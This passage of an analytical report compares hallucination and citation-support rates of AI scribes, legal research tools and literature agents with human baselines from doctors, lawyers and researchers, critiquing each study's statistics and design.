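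The choice of products could easily explain part of this. Palm and colleagues tested only their own product, while the VHA averaged results across 11, and a few bad ones could have pulled the average down. Reddy and colleagues couldn't report results for specific vendors because of their contracts, but products do differ. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which 18 emergency physicians tried two AI scribes, and notes from one scored 39 on a modified PDQI-9, against 36.5 for the other. The recordings also differed, because Palm and colleagues excluded any that were too poor to transcribe, whereas the VHA made some difficult on purpose.

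The studies also have opposite weaknesses in their samples. The VHA study had many writers but only five visits, and having 30 raters doesn't make up for that. Palm and colleagues had 97 visits but only five human writers, so one talented or careless physician could change the result for a specialty. Their obstetrician's notes averaged 4.75 out of 5, and the two reviewers in that specialty preferred them to the AI notes 88 and 65 percent of the time. In general medicine, orthopedics and cardiology, all six reviewers preferred the AI notes more often.

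Finally, the two studies measure hallucination differently. A reviewer who finds one invented symptom must answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, but might still rate the note 4 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. Comparing the gap of 11 percentage points in one study with the gap of 0.9 scale points in the other therefore can't show which study's AI notes contained more invented details.

### Notes by the doctor who saw the patient

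Foo and colleagues had two Australian general practitioners (GPs) conduct four acted consultations and write their own notes on a laptop. Four AI scribes ran during the consultations and also produced notes. Three other GPs watched the videos and rated all 20 notes without knowing their sources. The human notes had the lowest average score, 38 out of 50, compared with 40 to 45 for the AI scribes, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. The human notes ranked second to last on freedom from hallucination.

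The doctors' notes got a low hallucination score because raters counted details that weren't in the transcript as hallucinations. One doctor said only "let's get some blood tests done" but wrote down which tests, including one of liver function. Another note recorded a high body mass index when the conversation had mentioned only the patient's weight. A third included a plan to discuss alcohol at the next visit, which nobody had said aloud. But the doctor who orders a test is the best authority on which test it is. Most readers would want that detail in the note, and an AI scribe that guessed it would deserve much less credit, even if the guess was right.

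The evidence for the ranking is weak. One rater gave the human notes an average of 27, while the other two gave them 46 and 40, each tied with the lowest-scoring AI scribe. The raters agreed poorly about hallucination, with an intraclass correlation of 0.30 even after averaging their scores. The doctors also worked under more realistic conditions than the VHA's note-writers, who did not have to run the consultation while documenting it.

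*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports an outpatient trial in which AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 for quality and clinicians' notes scored 34.6, mainly because the AI notes were more thorough and better organized. Clinicians' notes still scored slightly higher for accuracy, 4.83 against 4.67, but 18 pairs of notes are too few to establish so small a difference.

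### Discharge summaries

A discharge summary tells the patient's next doctor what happened in the hospital. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues (2024) counted individual errors in these documents. They randomly chose 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, and had GPT-4 Turbo write a summary from the notes of each stay. The physicians' summaries were already in the record. For each stay, two hospital doctors checked both summaries against all the earlier notes without knowing which was which.

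| Average errors per summary | Physicians | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| All errors | 1.82 | 2.91 |

The physicians' summaries had slightly more hallucinations (31 against 23 in 100 summaries), but the difference could easily be chance. Williams and colleagues suggest that some of the physicians' hallucinations may have been new information that nobody had yet put in the notes, though they don't rule out mistakes in reconstructing what had happened. The reviewers did not look for evidence outside the notes, so nobody knows how many of the 31 were true.

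GPT-4 Turbo made significantly more errors of the other two types. The reviewers also rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, and the average was almost the same for the model (1.35) and physicians (1.34). Because the model made more errors, its summaries received a higher overall harm score, 0.84 against 0.36, but both averages fall below the level for mild distress or inconvenience. Eleven errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. Ten of these were omissions, one was an inaccuracy, and none was an invented detail.

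The blinding may have been imperfect, because the physicians' summaries contained more abbreviations and redacted names. The error counts include anything that either reviewer flagged, since a third doctor merged duplicates but did not require both reviewers to agree.

A larger Dutch study from April 2025, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found no significant difference in correctness across 292 pairs of summaries. However, the median rating was 5 out of 5 for both groups, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. On a separate question about trust, both reviewers trusted 95.5 percent of the physicians' summaries but 85.3 percent of the AI summaries.

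All these comparisons use unedited AI drafts, but hospitals expect a clinician to correct the draft before it enters the record. The closest evidence on that process comes from a pilot with 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts. Polished text may have made the junior doctors less suspicious. If so, having clinicians review every draft will remove fewer errors than hospitals hope.

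### Can clinicians agree on what the record supports?

Most of these studies depend on a few reviewers' verdicts, so it matters how often another clinician would agree. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this agreement in *VeriFact*. For 100 patients, they took the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay and had the open model Llama 3.1 70B write another version from the patients' earlier notes. They then split both versions into 13,290 statements, some full sentences and some short claims.

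Three clinicians judged each statement as Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed by the record, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. "Not Supported" covers statements that the record contradicts or only partly supports, and "Not Addressed" covers those about things the record doesn't mention. One AI summary, for example, attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock, but the notes showed that doctors had inserted it for a procedure. The 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours on this work, or about two and a half minutes per judgment.

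| Statements | Agreement on all statements | Agreement where at least one clinician chose Not Supported |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, short claims | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 31.4% |
| Human-written, short claims | 73.3% | 33.2% |
| Human-written, sentences | 66.6% | 32.1% |

The last column matters more for hallucination rates, but its percentages are averages over pairs of clinicians. If one of three clinicians chooses Not Supported and the other two agree on a different label, only one of the three pairs agrees, or 33 percent. Figures this close to 33 percent mean that unanimous verdicts of Not Supported were rare. At least one clinician chose that label for 3,402 statements, and the three gave three different verdicts on 478 of them. These numbers imply that all three agreed on Not Supported for only about 6 percent of the 3,402.

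Some of these disputes were only about which of the two negative labels to use. Even so, one reviewer marking a statement as a "hallucination" is weak evidence that a second reviewer would mark it too. Small differences, such as 31 versus 23 hallucinations, are therefore even harder to interpret.

Agreement was lower on the human text mainly because the record was incomplete. The hospital database contained notes from intensive care and reports of heart tests and scans, but no notes from other wards or outpatient clinics. The original doctors had used those notes and had also talked to patients and colleagues, while Llama had only the database. The human text therefore contained many statements that the available record couldn't support, and it would be wrong to count them all as inventions.

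Nearly 20 percent of the sentences from human summaries also had nothing definite to check, because they were instructions, questions or incomplete statements. Using a model to split the text into short claims solved most of this problem but could create new errors. One AI summary listed several tests and then several conditions that they had ruled out. The model turned these lists into the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which was not what the summary meant.

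Chung and colleagues also built an automatic checker, VeriFact, which they suggest exceeds the average clinician at this task, but a fair comparison would probably show no clear advantage. They compare VeriFact's 92.7 percent agreement with the final answer key to the clinicians' 88.5 percent agreement with one another. The first figure is for sentences and the second is for short claims, on which VeriFact scored 88.8 percent. Agreement with a single colleague is also a harder standard than agreement with a majority. Leaving aside three-way splits, the average clinician must have matched the majority on about 94 percent of the short claims and 92 percent of the sentences in the AI summaries, though these figures are inflated because the clinicians' own votes helped to form the majority.

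### A 12 percent rate with no human baseline

A preprint from August 2026 evaluated IP Insights, a tool that summarizes patient records inside Epic, a widely used hospital record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that an automatic detector flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 small claims in 671 summaries. The headline's "percent of time" is misleading because the figure is a share of claims. On average, the detector flagged roughly seven of the about 60 claims in a summary.

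Yesil Science describes no comparison with summaries by clinicians. Physicians checked the detector and answered a survey about the tool. They disagreed with the detector on about nine of 295 claims from five summaries. If the detector made errors at the same rate elsewhere, the true share of hallucinated claims could be from about 9 to 15 percent, depending on whether those errors were false alarms or misses. To find out whether the tool's summaries contain more invented details than doctors' summaries, the researchers would need to run the same detector on physicians' summaries of the same patients, then check by hand whether the flagged details were invented or the doctors knew them from elsewhere.

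## Do lawyers give better supported answers than AI research tools?

Lawyers normally cite the statutes and court decisions behind an answer, so an evaluator can look them up. This makes legal research a better setting for an author baseline than medical notes, where doctors often knew things the record left out. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a report by a company that tests AI models, compares lawyers with four AI products on the same research questions. The lawyers scored lower on every criterion, including citations. But the evaluators scored quality and didn't count invented statements, so the results don't show who hallucinates less.

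### The Vals AI study

Law firms including Reed Smith, Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions about US law, each with a reference answer and sources. Vals AI later dropped one question because the question named the wrong jurisdiction. The study tested three specialist legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, along with ChatGPT. The lawyers came from a US law firm and had experience doing research for clients. They had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI, so the study compares lawyers who had ordinary legal databases with AI tools working alone.

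Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who had written them. At least two evaluators scored each answer, and a third checked any score of zero. Accuracy made up 50 percent of the total, "authoritativeness" (the cited sources) 40 percent, and "appropriateness" (clarity and presentation) 10 percent. The table takes the scores for each criterion from *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) and the overall scores from *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

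| | Accuracy | Authoritativeness | Appropriateness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal AI products (average) | 80% | 76% | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 70% | 67% | 74% |
| Lawyers | 71% | 68% | 60% | 69% |

The individual products scored from 74 to 78 percent overall. The lawyers came last on all three criteria, so no choice of weights could have put them ahead. On citations, though, they were only two points behind ChatGPT.

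The authoritativeness score reflects how strong an answer's sources are as well as whether they support it, so it isn't a measure of grounding in the usual sense. An answer needed the sources listed in the reference answer to earn all three points, and valid but weaker sources earned two. An answer with some of the right sources got one point if it also cited something that didn't support it or left out a needed citation. A lawyer who omitted a citation could therefore get the same score as a model that invented one.

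### How certain is the gap?

The accuracy gap between the lawyers and a typical product was nine points (80 against 71). As a first estimate of its uncertainty, suppose that every answer was simply right or wrong and that each side answered 200 unrelated questions. The 95 percent confidence interval would be

9 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 200) × 100 = 9 ± 8.4 points,

or from about 0.6 to 17.4 points. On this estimate, the AI lead is only just distinguishable from chance.

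The real scores were more precise than that because evaluators gave partial credit. An answer could get 0, 1, 2 or 3 points for accuracy, and such scores vary less than all-or-nothing ones with the same average. Vals AI doesn't publish how many answers got each score, but these invented distributions match the two averages:

| Points for accuracy | AI product | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 40% |
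| 2 | 22% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 21% |
| 0 | 6% | 3% |
| Average, as a share of 3 points | 80% | 71% |

With these distributions, the margin would shrink from 8.4 to 5.7 points either way.

Both sides also answered the same questions, and a hard question tends to lower everyone's score. Comparing the scores question by question removes some of that shared variation. A later benchmark, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same 413 questions. Claude led by about three points. The margin of error on that lead is 6.7 points if the two sets of results are treated as unrelated, but 4.5 points if they are paired by question. Lawyers and models probably differ more than two models do in which questions they find hard. If their scores had a modest correlation of 0.3, the margin in the invented example would be 4.8 points, and the interval would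 run from about 4 to 14.

This would be fairly good evidence that the AI product did better than these particular lawyers. It would be weaker evidence about lawyers in general, because some lawyers are better researchers than others and Vals AI doesn't say how many took part. If four lawyers answered 50 questions each, and lawyers' true averages had a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin of error would grow from 4.8 to about 9 points and the interval would just reach zero. With 20 lawyers, the margin would be about 6 points.

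The group of lawyers could well have been small. According to the legal technology site LawSites, they took an average of about 1,400 seconds (23 minutes) per question. If one lawyer answered each question, the whole set took about 78 hours, or a working week for two people.

The scoring is also somewhat noisy. On a sample question about campaign contributions, ChatGPT told the user where to look instead of attempting an answer, but the evaluators still gave it an average of half a point. Vals AI says this was "for unknown reasons".

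### Three figures that don't fit together

Vals AI also reports that the AI products scored higher than the lawyers on 150 questions, or 75 percent, by an average of 31 points. On questions where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9 points. If these averages cover all the questions, the overall AI lead should be

0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points.

In the published overall scores, the AI tools lead by only 5 to 9 points, or about 7 on average. For the figures to be consistent, the AI lead on those 150 questions would have to average about 13 points instead of 31, or the lawyers' lead on the rest would have to be about 64 points instead of 9. Allowing for ties would make the lawyers' required lead even larger.

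Vals AI doesn't explain how it calculated these figures. It may have compared the lawyers with whichever AI product did best on each question. The best of four answers could plausibly average 90 percent even if each product averages 74 to 78, which would produce a gap of 21 points. But users wouldn't know in advance which product would give the best answer, so the overall scores are the fairer comparison.

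Press accounts don't settle whether lawyers give better supported answers. LawSites describes 210 questions and an AI lead on 15 of 21 question types, while Vals AI describes 200 questions and ten types. Scott writes that lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the more complex kinds of question, but in the original report that figure is their lead on all the individual questions where they did better.

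### Short answers and partial credit

The lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the AI products, even though their averages were lower. Vals AI thinks this is because lawyers write short, direct answers, which were often correct but left out parts of the reference answer. The scoring guide makes this plausible, because an answer that reached the correct conclusion but omitted something significant from the reference could get only one or two points for accuracy. In the invented distributions above, for example, the lawyers reach a substantively correct answer 97 percent of the time and the AI product 94 percent, but the AI product scores nine points higher.

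Brevity can't explain every low score. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations and trade associations. The lawyers scored 18 percent and the AI products scored 80 to 100 percent. The lawyers' answer didn't analyze the exceptions, but it also relied on a case that wasn't authoritative, so the problem was its support as well as its length.

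Technical faults caused some of the AI products' zeros. Counsel Stack returned nothing for four questions and Midpage returned nothing for three. A missing answer and a confident wrong one both score zero under the guide, but a user would regard them very differently.

The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types. Vals AI attributes this to a better understanding of context, complex work across several jurisdictions, and synthesis that requires judgment. One example is a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognized this as a securities question and scored 100 percent. The AI products scored between 3 and 80 percent, and some treated it as a real estate question.

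The results by question type are much less certain than the overall result. Under the same assumptions as before, a type with 20 questions would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and one type, a survey of the law in all 50 states, had only one question. The explanation about jurisdictions also doesn't fit well with another of Vals AI's findings. Only 14 questions involved more than one jurisdiction, and the lawyers and every AI tool except ChatGPT did significantly worse on them.

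### Which products and lawyers took part?

Vals AI allowed vendors to withdraw their products before publication. vLex, which makes the research tool Vincent AI, agreed to take part and then withdrew, saying that the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which own the best-known American legal databases, did not opt in. This doesn't make the published scores wrong, but vendors could have removed weak products from the results, so the AI lead can't be assumed to hold for legal research tools in general.

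Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers. Blind scoring by outside evaluators limits how much this could have affected the scores, but does less to prevent it from influencing earlier choices, such as which lawyers to recruit and how complete an answer had to be.

Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* objects that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to spend a long time on each question and no supervising partner to send back weak work. Vals AI wanted to measure the average lawyer, which is reasonable but different from measuring the best work a law firm can do. The article also quotes Tara Waters, who worked on the study, as saying that it didn't test research for court filings, where fabricated citations have caused the most trouble.

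An earlier Vals AI study, from February 2025, covered seven other kinds of legal work. Its lawyers came from Cognia Law, a legal services company, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Vals AI reports that the AI tools did better than the lawyers on four tasks involving document analysis and finding information, and matched them on writing chronologies. The lawyers did better at editing contracts and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. However, only one AI product attempted the EDGAR task, so that result is weak evidence of what other tools could do.

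### Hallucination rates without a lawyer baseline

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) measured what the Vals AI scores leave out. They wrote or collected 202 legal queries and registered them publicly before testing, so they couldn't choose queries based on the results. They ran the queries on three commercial tools that search a legal database before answering, then checked every answer by hand.

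They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false information or claimed support from a source that didn't provide it. They labeled a correct answer with no citations "incomplete." They also required sources to be good law, so a faithful description of an overruled case could still count as a hallucination.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
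| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17–18% | 175 |

Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real cases. For example, Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, though the court had held the opposite. Anyone who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

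Length probably accounts for some of the difference between the tools. If every word carried the same risk as in Lexis+ AI's answers, a 350-word answer would contain a hallucination about 26 percent of the time, so length alone wouldn't explain the 33 percent rate for Westlaw's tool. Ask Practical Law AI has a low rate mainly because it often gave no usable answer. Nearly half of its complete answers contained hallucinations, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

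To check the labels, a fourth person independently labeled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label 85.4 percent of the time (kappa of 0.77). This is good agreement for such complex answers, but the sample is small.

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports a rate of 43 percent for GPT-4 in the same study. GPT-4 had no database to search, and Magesh and colleagues had told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have raised its rate.

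No lawyers answered the 202 queries, so we can't tell from this study whether lawyers would have done better or worse than 17 percent. Short answers would have hurt lawyers less here than in the Vals AI study, because Magesh and colleagues counted partial answers as correct if nothing in them was false. The queries were deliberately challenging, and Magesh and colleagues say their rates don't estimate how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary use. The tools they tested are also now more than two years old.

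Newer models haven't necessarily solved the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research finding that hallucinated citation rates did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. It also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker's counts can't serve as a baseline either, because they leave out filings without such errors and because in each case a person also failed to catch the mistake before filing.

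### Law students with and without AI

A randomized trial comes closer to a human baseline for legal hallucinations. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), upper-level law students completed legal assignments with Vincent AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. The researchers asked 127 students (LawSites, *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve*, 2025) to complete six tasks with and without AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The rates below assume that every student finished all six tasks and that the assignments were split equally among the three conditions, or 254 per condition.

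| Condition | Hallucinations found | Per 100 assignments |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1.6 |
| Vincent AI | 3 | 1.2 |
| o1-preview | 11 | 4.3 |

vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) announced that its tool produced "even fewer" hallucinations than humans. A difference of three against four is no evidence of that, and the *AI-Powered Lawyering* abstract more sensibly describes the two numbers as roughly the same. Even the higher count for o1-preview is uncertain. If the o1-preview and no-AI conditions had equal numbers of assignments and equal true rates, and each hallucination were independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12 percent of the time.

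The trial shows that people can produce hallucinations in legal work without AI. But it doesn't measure the tools alone, because the students could have removed an AI tool's errors before submitting their work, or added errors of their own. Students are also an uncertain substitute for practicing lawyers, a problem that *Judge AI* (2026) raises about legal AI studies more generally.

Other recent trials have a similar design. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an AI assistant made people faster and more accurate at reviewing debt collection cases. In *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, from the University of Minnesota Law School, about 100 law students wrote and revised a legal memo, and one group worked mostly without AI. Both studies have a human control group, but they test whether AI helps people, not whether AI answers are better supported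 than lawyers' answers.

### A stricter benchmark in 2026

*Legal Research Bench*, which Vals AI researchers published in October 2026, uses a much stricter standard than the company's earlier study. Practicing attorneys wrote 413 questions and listed everything a correct answer had to contain, an average of 9.4 items per question. An answer passes only if it contains every item and all its cited sources pass verification. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 13 models released between February and June 2026, gave passing answers to 42.9 percent of the questions, but scored 85.4 percent with partial credit.

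No lawyers took the test, so the result does not show that lawyers are far more reliable. The attorneys' reference answers would presumably pass, since the same attorneys decided what a passing answer needed, but another lawyer could easily leave something out. A lawyer who satisfied each of nine items 95 percent of the time, independently, would pass only 63 percent of the questions. The short answers that lost partial credit in 2025 would often fail completely under this rule.

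The attorneys do provide a baseline for grading. Three of them and three candidate AI graders each judged 341 items from the models' answers. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that all three AI graders did better than the human baseline. They base this on GPT-5.4, the grader they chose, matching the attorneys' majority verdict 87.4 percent of the time, while the attorneys agreed 83.4 percent of the time. However, the paper's results table describes the 83.4 percent as agreement between pairs of attorneys. If so, the comparison would be uneven in the same way as the one in *VeriFact*, and the average attorney would have matched the majority about 92 percent of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, like the clinicians', but the comparison doesn't show that the AI graders were better.

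A lawyer baseline for the benchmark's own questions would take far less time than writing the questions did. Each question took about four attorney-hours to write and review, or roughly 1,650 hours in all. At the pace of the lawyers in the 2025 study, outside lawyers could answer a random 50 of the questions in about 19 hours. At a quarter of that pace, they would need less than 80 hours.

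## How accurate are researchers' own citations and literature answers?

The scientific literature contains millions of claims that researchers have paired with citations. Checking whether the cited papers support those claims gives a baseline for how accurately researchers cite, and it requires no experiment. Medical researchers have been running such checks since the 1980s.

A citation can fail because the cited work doesn't exist, because the reference has the wrong authors, year or page numbers, or because a real and correctly listed paper doesn't support the claim. People who study citations call wrong details "citation errors". They call unsupported claims, which are failures of grounding, "quotation errors", even when the author has paraphrased the source.

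### How often does the cited paper not support the claim?

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations. They estimate that 16.9 percent of quotations contain an error (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0) and that 8.0 percent contain a major one (6.4 to 10.0). The error rate showed no trend over quotations published from 1984 to 2022, almost all of which predate chatbots.

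Baethge and Jergas used each study's own definition of a major error, because the field has no single standard. A major error usually means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. For example, one author wrote that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the condition. A minor error gets a detail wrong, such as writing "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In the seven studies that measured agreement between raters, kappa averaged 0.73.

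The total also includes secondary quotations, where an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another paper. A grounding check would normally pass these, because the cited review does contain the finding. A strict check would fail both major and minor errors, about 16 percent in total, while a lenient one would fail only the 8 percent that are major.

These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. Many studies divided errors by the number of references checked rather than the number of quotations, but authors quote the same reference 1.56 times on average. Baethge and Jergas therefore estimated the number of quotations for 22 studies, which lowers the error rate by about a third. Their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported a total error rate of 25.4 percent. They recalculated the same 28 studies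 with the new denominator and got 17.0 percent, so the apparent improvement since 2015 comes from the change of method.

The 24 studies that needed no such estimate found errors in 21.5 percent of quotations. If some of the other 22 studies checked only one quotation per reference, the adjustment makes researchers look more accurate than they are. Results also vary so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent.

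### Invented references before and after chatbots

Complaints about invented references predate chatbots. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources are "occasionally even imaginary". The frequency of invented references is difficult to measure, because a reference that can't be found may be invented, badly formatted or missing from the databases.

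Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used changes over time to estimate how many references were hallucinated. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers released from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The share of references without a match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. The researchers treated the earlier share as their software's error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

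This method can only put an upper limit on the rate of invented references before chatbots. Automatic matching left 1.54 percent of references unmatched across all the years, and a search of Google Scholar then reduced that number. Even if every remaining reference were invented, the overall rate would be below 1.54 percent. The rate before chatbots was probably far lower, because the unmatched references that Zhao and colleagues inspected by hand mostly had formatting errors or cited works that the main databases don't list.

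*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) manually checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed 30 as hallucinated, all in the most recent papers. Three were in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE conference and 17 were in the 2026 proceedings. The researchers counted only cases they could prove, so finding none in older papers suggests that invented references were rare but doesn't rule them out.

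Two other audits count papers that contain at least one invented reference. One, a letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, covers biomedical articles and is described in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The other, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), covers three language-technology conferences, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives the yearly rates.

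| Audit | What the rate counts | Earliest rate | Later rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Papers with an invented reference | 0.04% (2023) | 0.22% (2025), 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers with an invented reference | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Zhao and colleagues | References above the earlier unmatched level | 0 by definition (before 2023) | 0.21–1.91% (August 2025) |

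Of these figures, the 2023 one is closest to a measured rate from before chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so many papers published in early 2023 were written without it.

All three audits show a steep rise, but their figures for its size differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 in the same archive over more than three years, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. The Topaz audit left out references without a PubMed identifier and didn't estimate how many invented references it missed, according to Practical Neurology. Invented papers have no identifier of their own, so this rule probably excluded most of them. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be somewhat too high if recent papers cite more works that the databases haven't yet listed.

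Methods of checking references also differ in how they separate invented references from real ones with wrong details. One reference in *Testing Our Foundations* has the title and venue of a real paper, but every listed author is wrong. The researchers counted it as hallucinated, but someone searching by title would count it as real.

Even the higher estimate for PubMed Central, 0.27 percent of references, is about one-thirtieth of the 8 percent rate of major quotation errors in medicine. Checking only that each cited paper exists will therefore miss most of the serious problems in a human-written paper.

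Checking whether cited papers exist catches many more errors when a model cites from memory. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenScholar* that 78.7 percent of the papers GPT-4o cited in computer science didn't exist, and 94.8 percent in biomedicine. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 later models with rates from 14 to 95 percent. Systems that search a database and cite only what they retrieve avoid most of this problem, and two of them have been compared directly with people.

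### Biologists against PaperQA2

PaperQA2, a research agent from the nonprofit FutureHouse, searches for papers, summarizes relevant passages, follows citations and writes an answer. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox et al., 2024) tested it on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. Each answer was meant to appear in the body of a single paper but not in its abstract.

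Nine PhD holders and students in biology or related sciences answered subsets of the questions. They had about a week for each set and could use any online tool except AI, though nobody could enforce that rule. They and PaperQA2 could both choose "insufficient information" instead of answering. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The last two columns can be calculated approximately from the first two.

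| | Accuracy | Precision | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66.0% | 85.2% | about 12% | about 22% |
| Biologists | 67.7% | 73.8% | about 24% | about 8% |

PaperQA2 gave about as many right answers as the biologists did, but half as many wrong ones. Skarlinski and colleagues call its precision superhuman, and the difference in precision is statistically significant.

The payment rules may explain much of the biologists' lower precision, though. The biologists earned a bonus for each correct answer and apparently lost nothing for a wrong one, so guessing paid better than declining. PaperQA2 was instructed to decline if the evidence was insufficient. If the biologists had declined as often as PaperQA2 did, and a quarter of the guesses they gave up would have been right, their precision would have been about 82 percent, close to PaperQA2's.

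PaperQA2's developers had also used LitQA2 to improve the system. To check for overfitting, they wrote 101 new questions after most of the engineering was finished. Accuracy barely changed, but precision, the measure on which they claim an advantage, fell from 91 to 82 percent with GPT-4-Turbo and by about 10 points with two other models. The new questions may have been harder, and the margins of error are wide, but 82 percent is probably a better estimate of the system's precision on unfamiliar questions.

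### Gene articles by PaperQA2 and Wikipedia editors

In the same study, researchers used PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles about 240 human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. They drew statements from both sets of articles, gave the references a uniform format and shuffled the statements. Four hired experts, without knowing which set each statement came from, then judged whether it had a citation and whether the cited source supported it.

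| | PaperQA2 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with a usable verdict | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

This is good evidence about grounding, because the experts were told to judge each statement only against its own citations, even if they knew it was true. Some failures were mild. For example, a link to a general database counted as unsupported if the reader would have to search it and combine the results. The researchers sorted the failures themselves and attributed 12 of PaperQA2's and 26 of Wikipedia's to faulty reasoning, such as contradicting the source or claiming more than it showed. Most of the others had a citation that was missing, misplaced or too broad.

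The verdicts were somewhat noisy, with experts agreeing on 31 of the 40 statements that two or more of them judged. The experts may also have recognized Wikipedia's style. The larger limitation is that anyone can edit Wikipedia, so although PaperQA2 did better than a widely used human reference work, the comparison doesn't show that it would do better than specialists writing about their own genes.

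### Experts' answers against OpenScholar

Asai and colleagues commissioned twelve specialists, all PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, to write 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine and answer them with citations. They could use search engines but not AI, and spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer. OpenScholar, which retrieves passages from 45 million papers, answered the same questions using either GPT-4o or a small model trained for the task. Sixteen experts compared the answers in pairs. Twelve of them had also written answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions.

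| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |
| OpenScholar with the small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |

OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts', which could have swayed the judges. Asai and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o shorten 50 of OpenScholar's answers to about the experts' length. The judges preferred the short versions to the experts' answers or called a tie 75 percent of the time, almost the same as for the full versions, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

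These preferences show little about hallucination. The judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little to read the cited papers. In a sample of their written explanations, they mentioned breadth of coverage most often and citations only 9 percent of the time.

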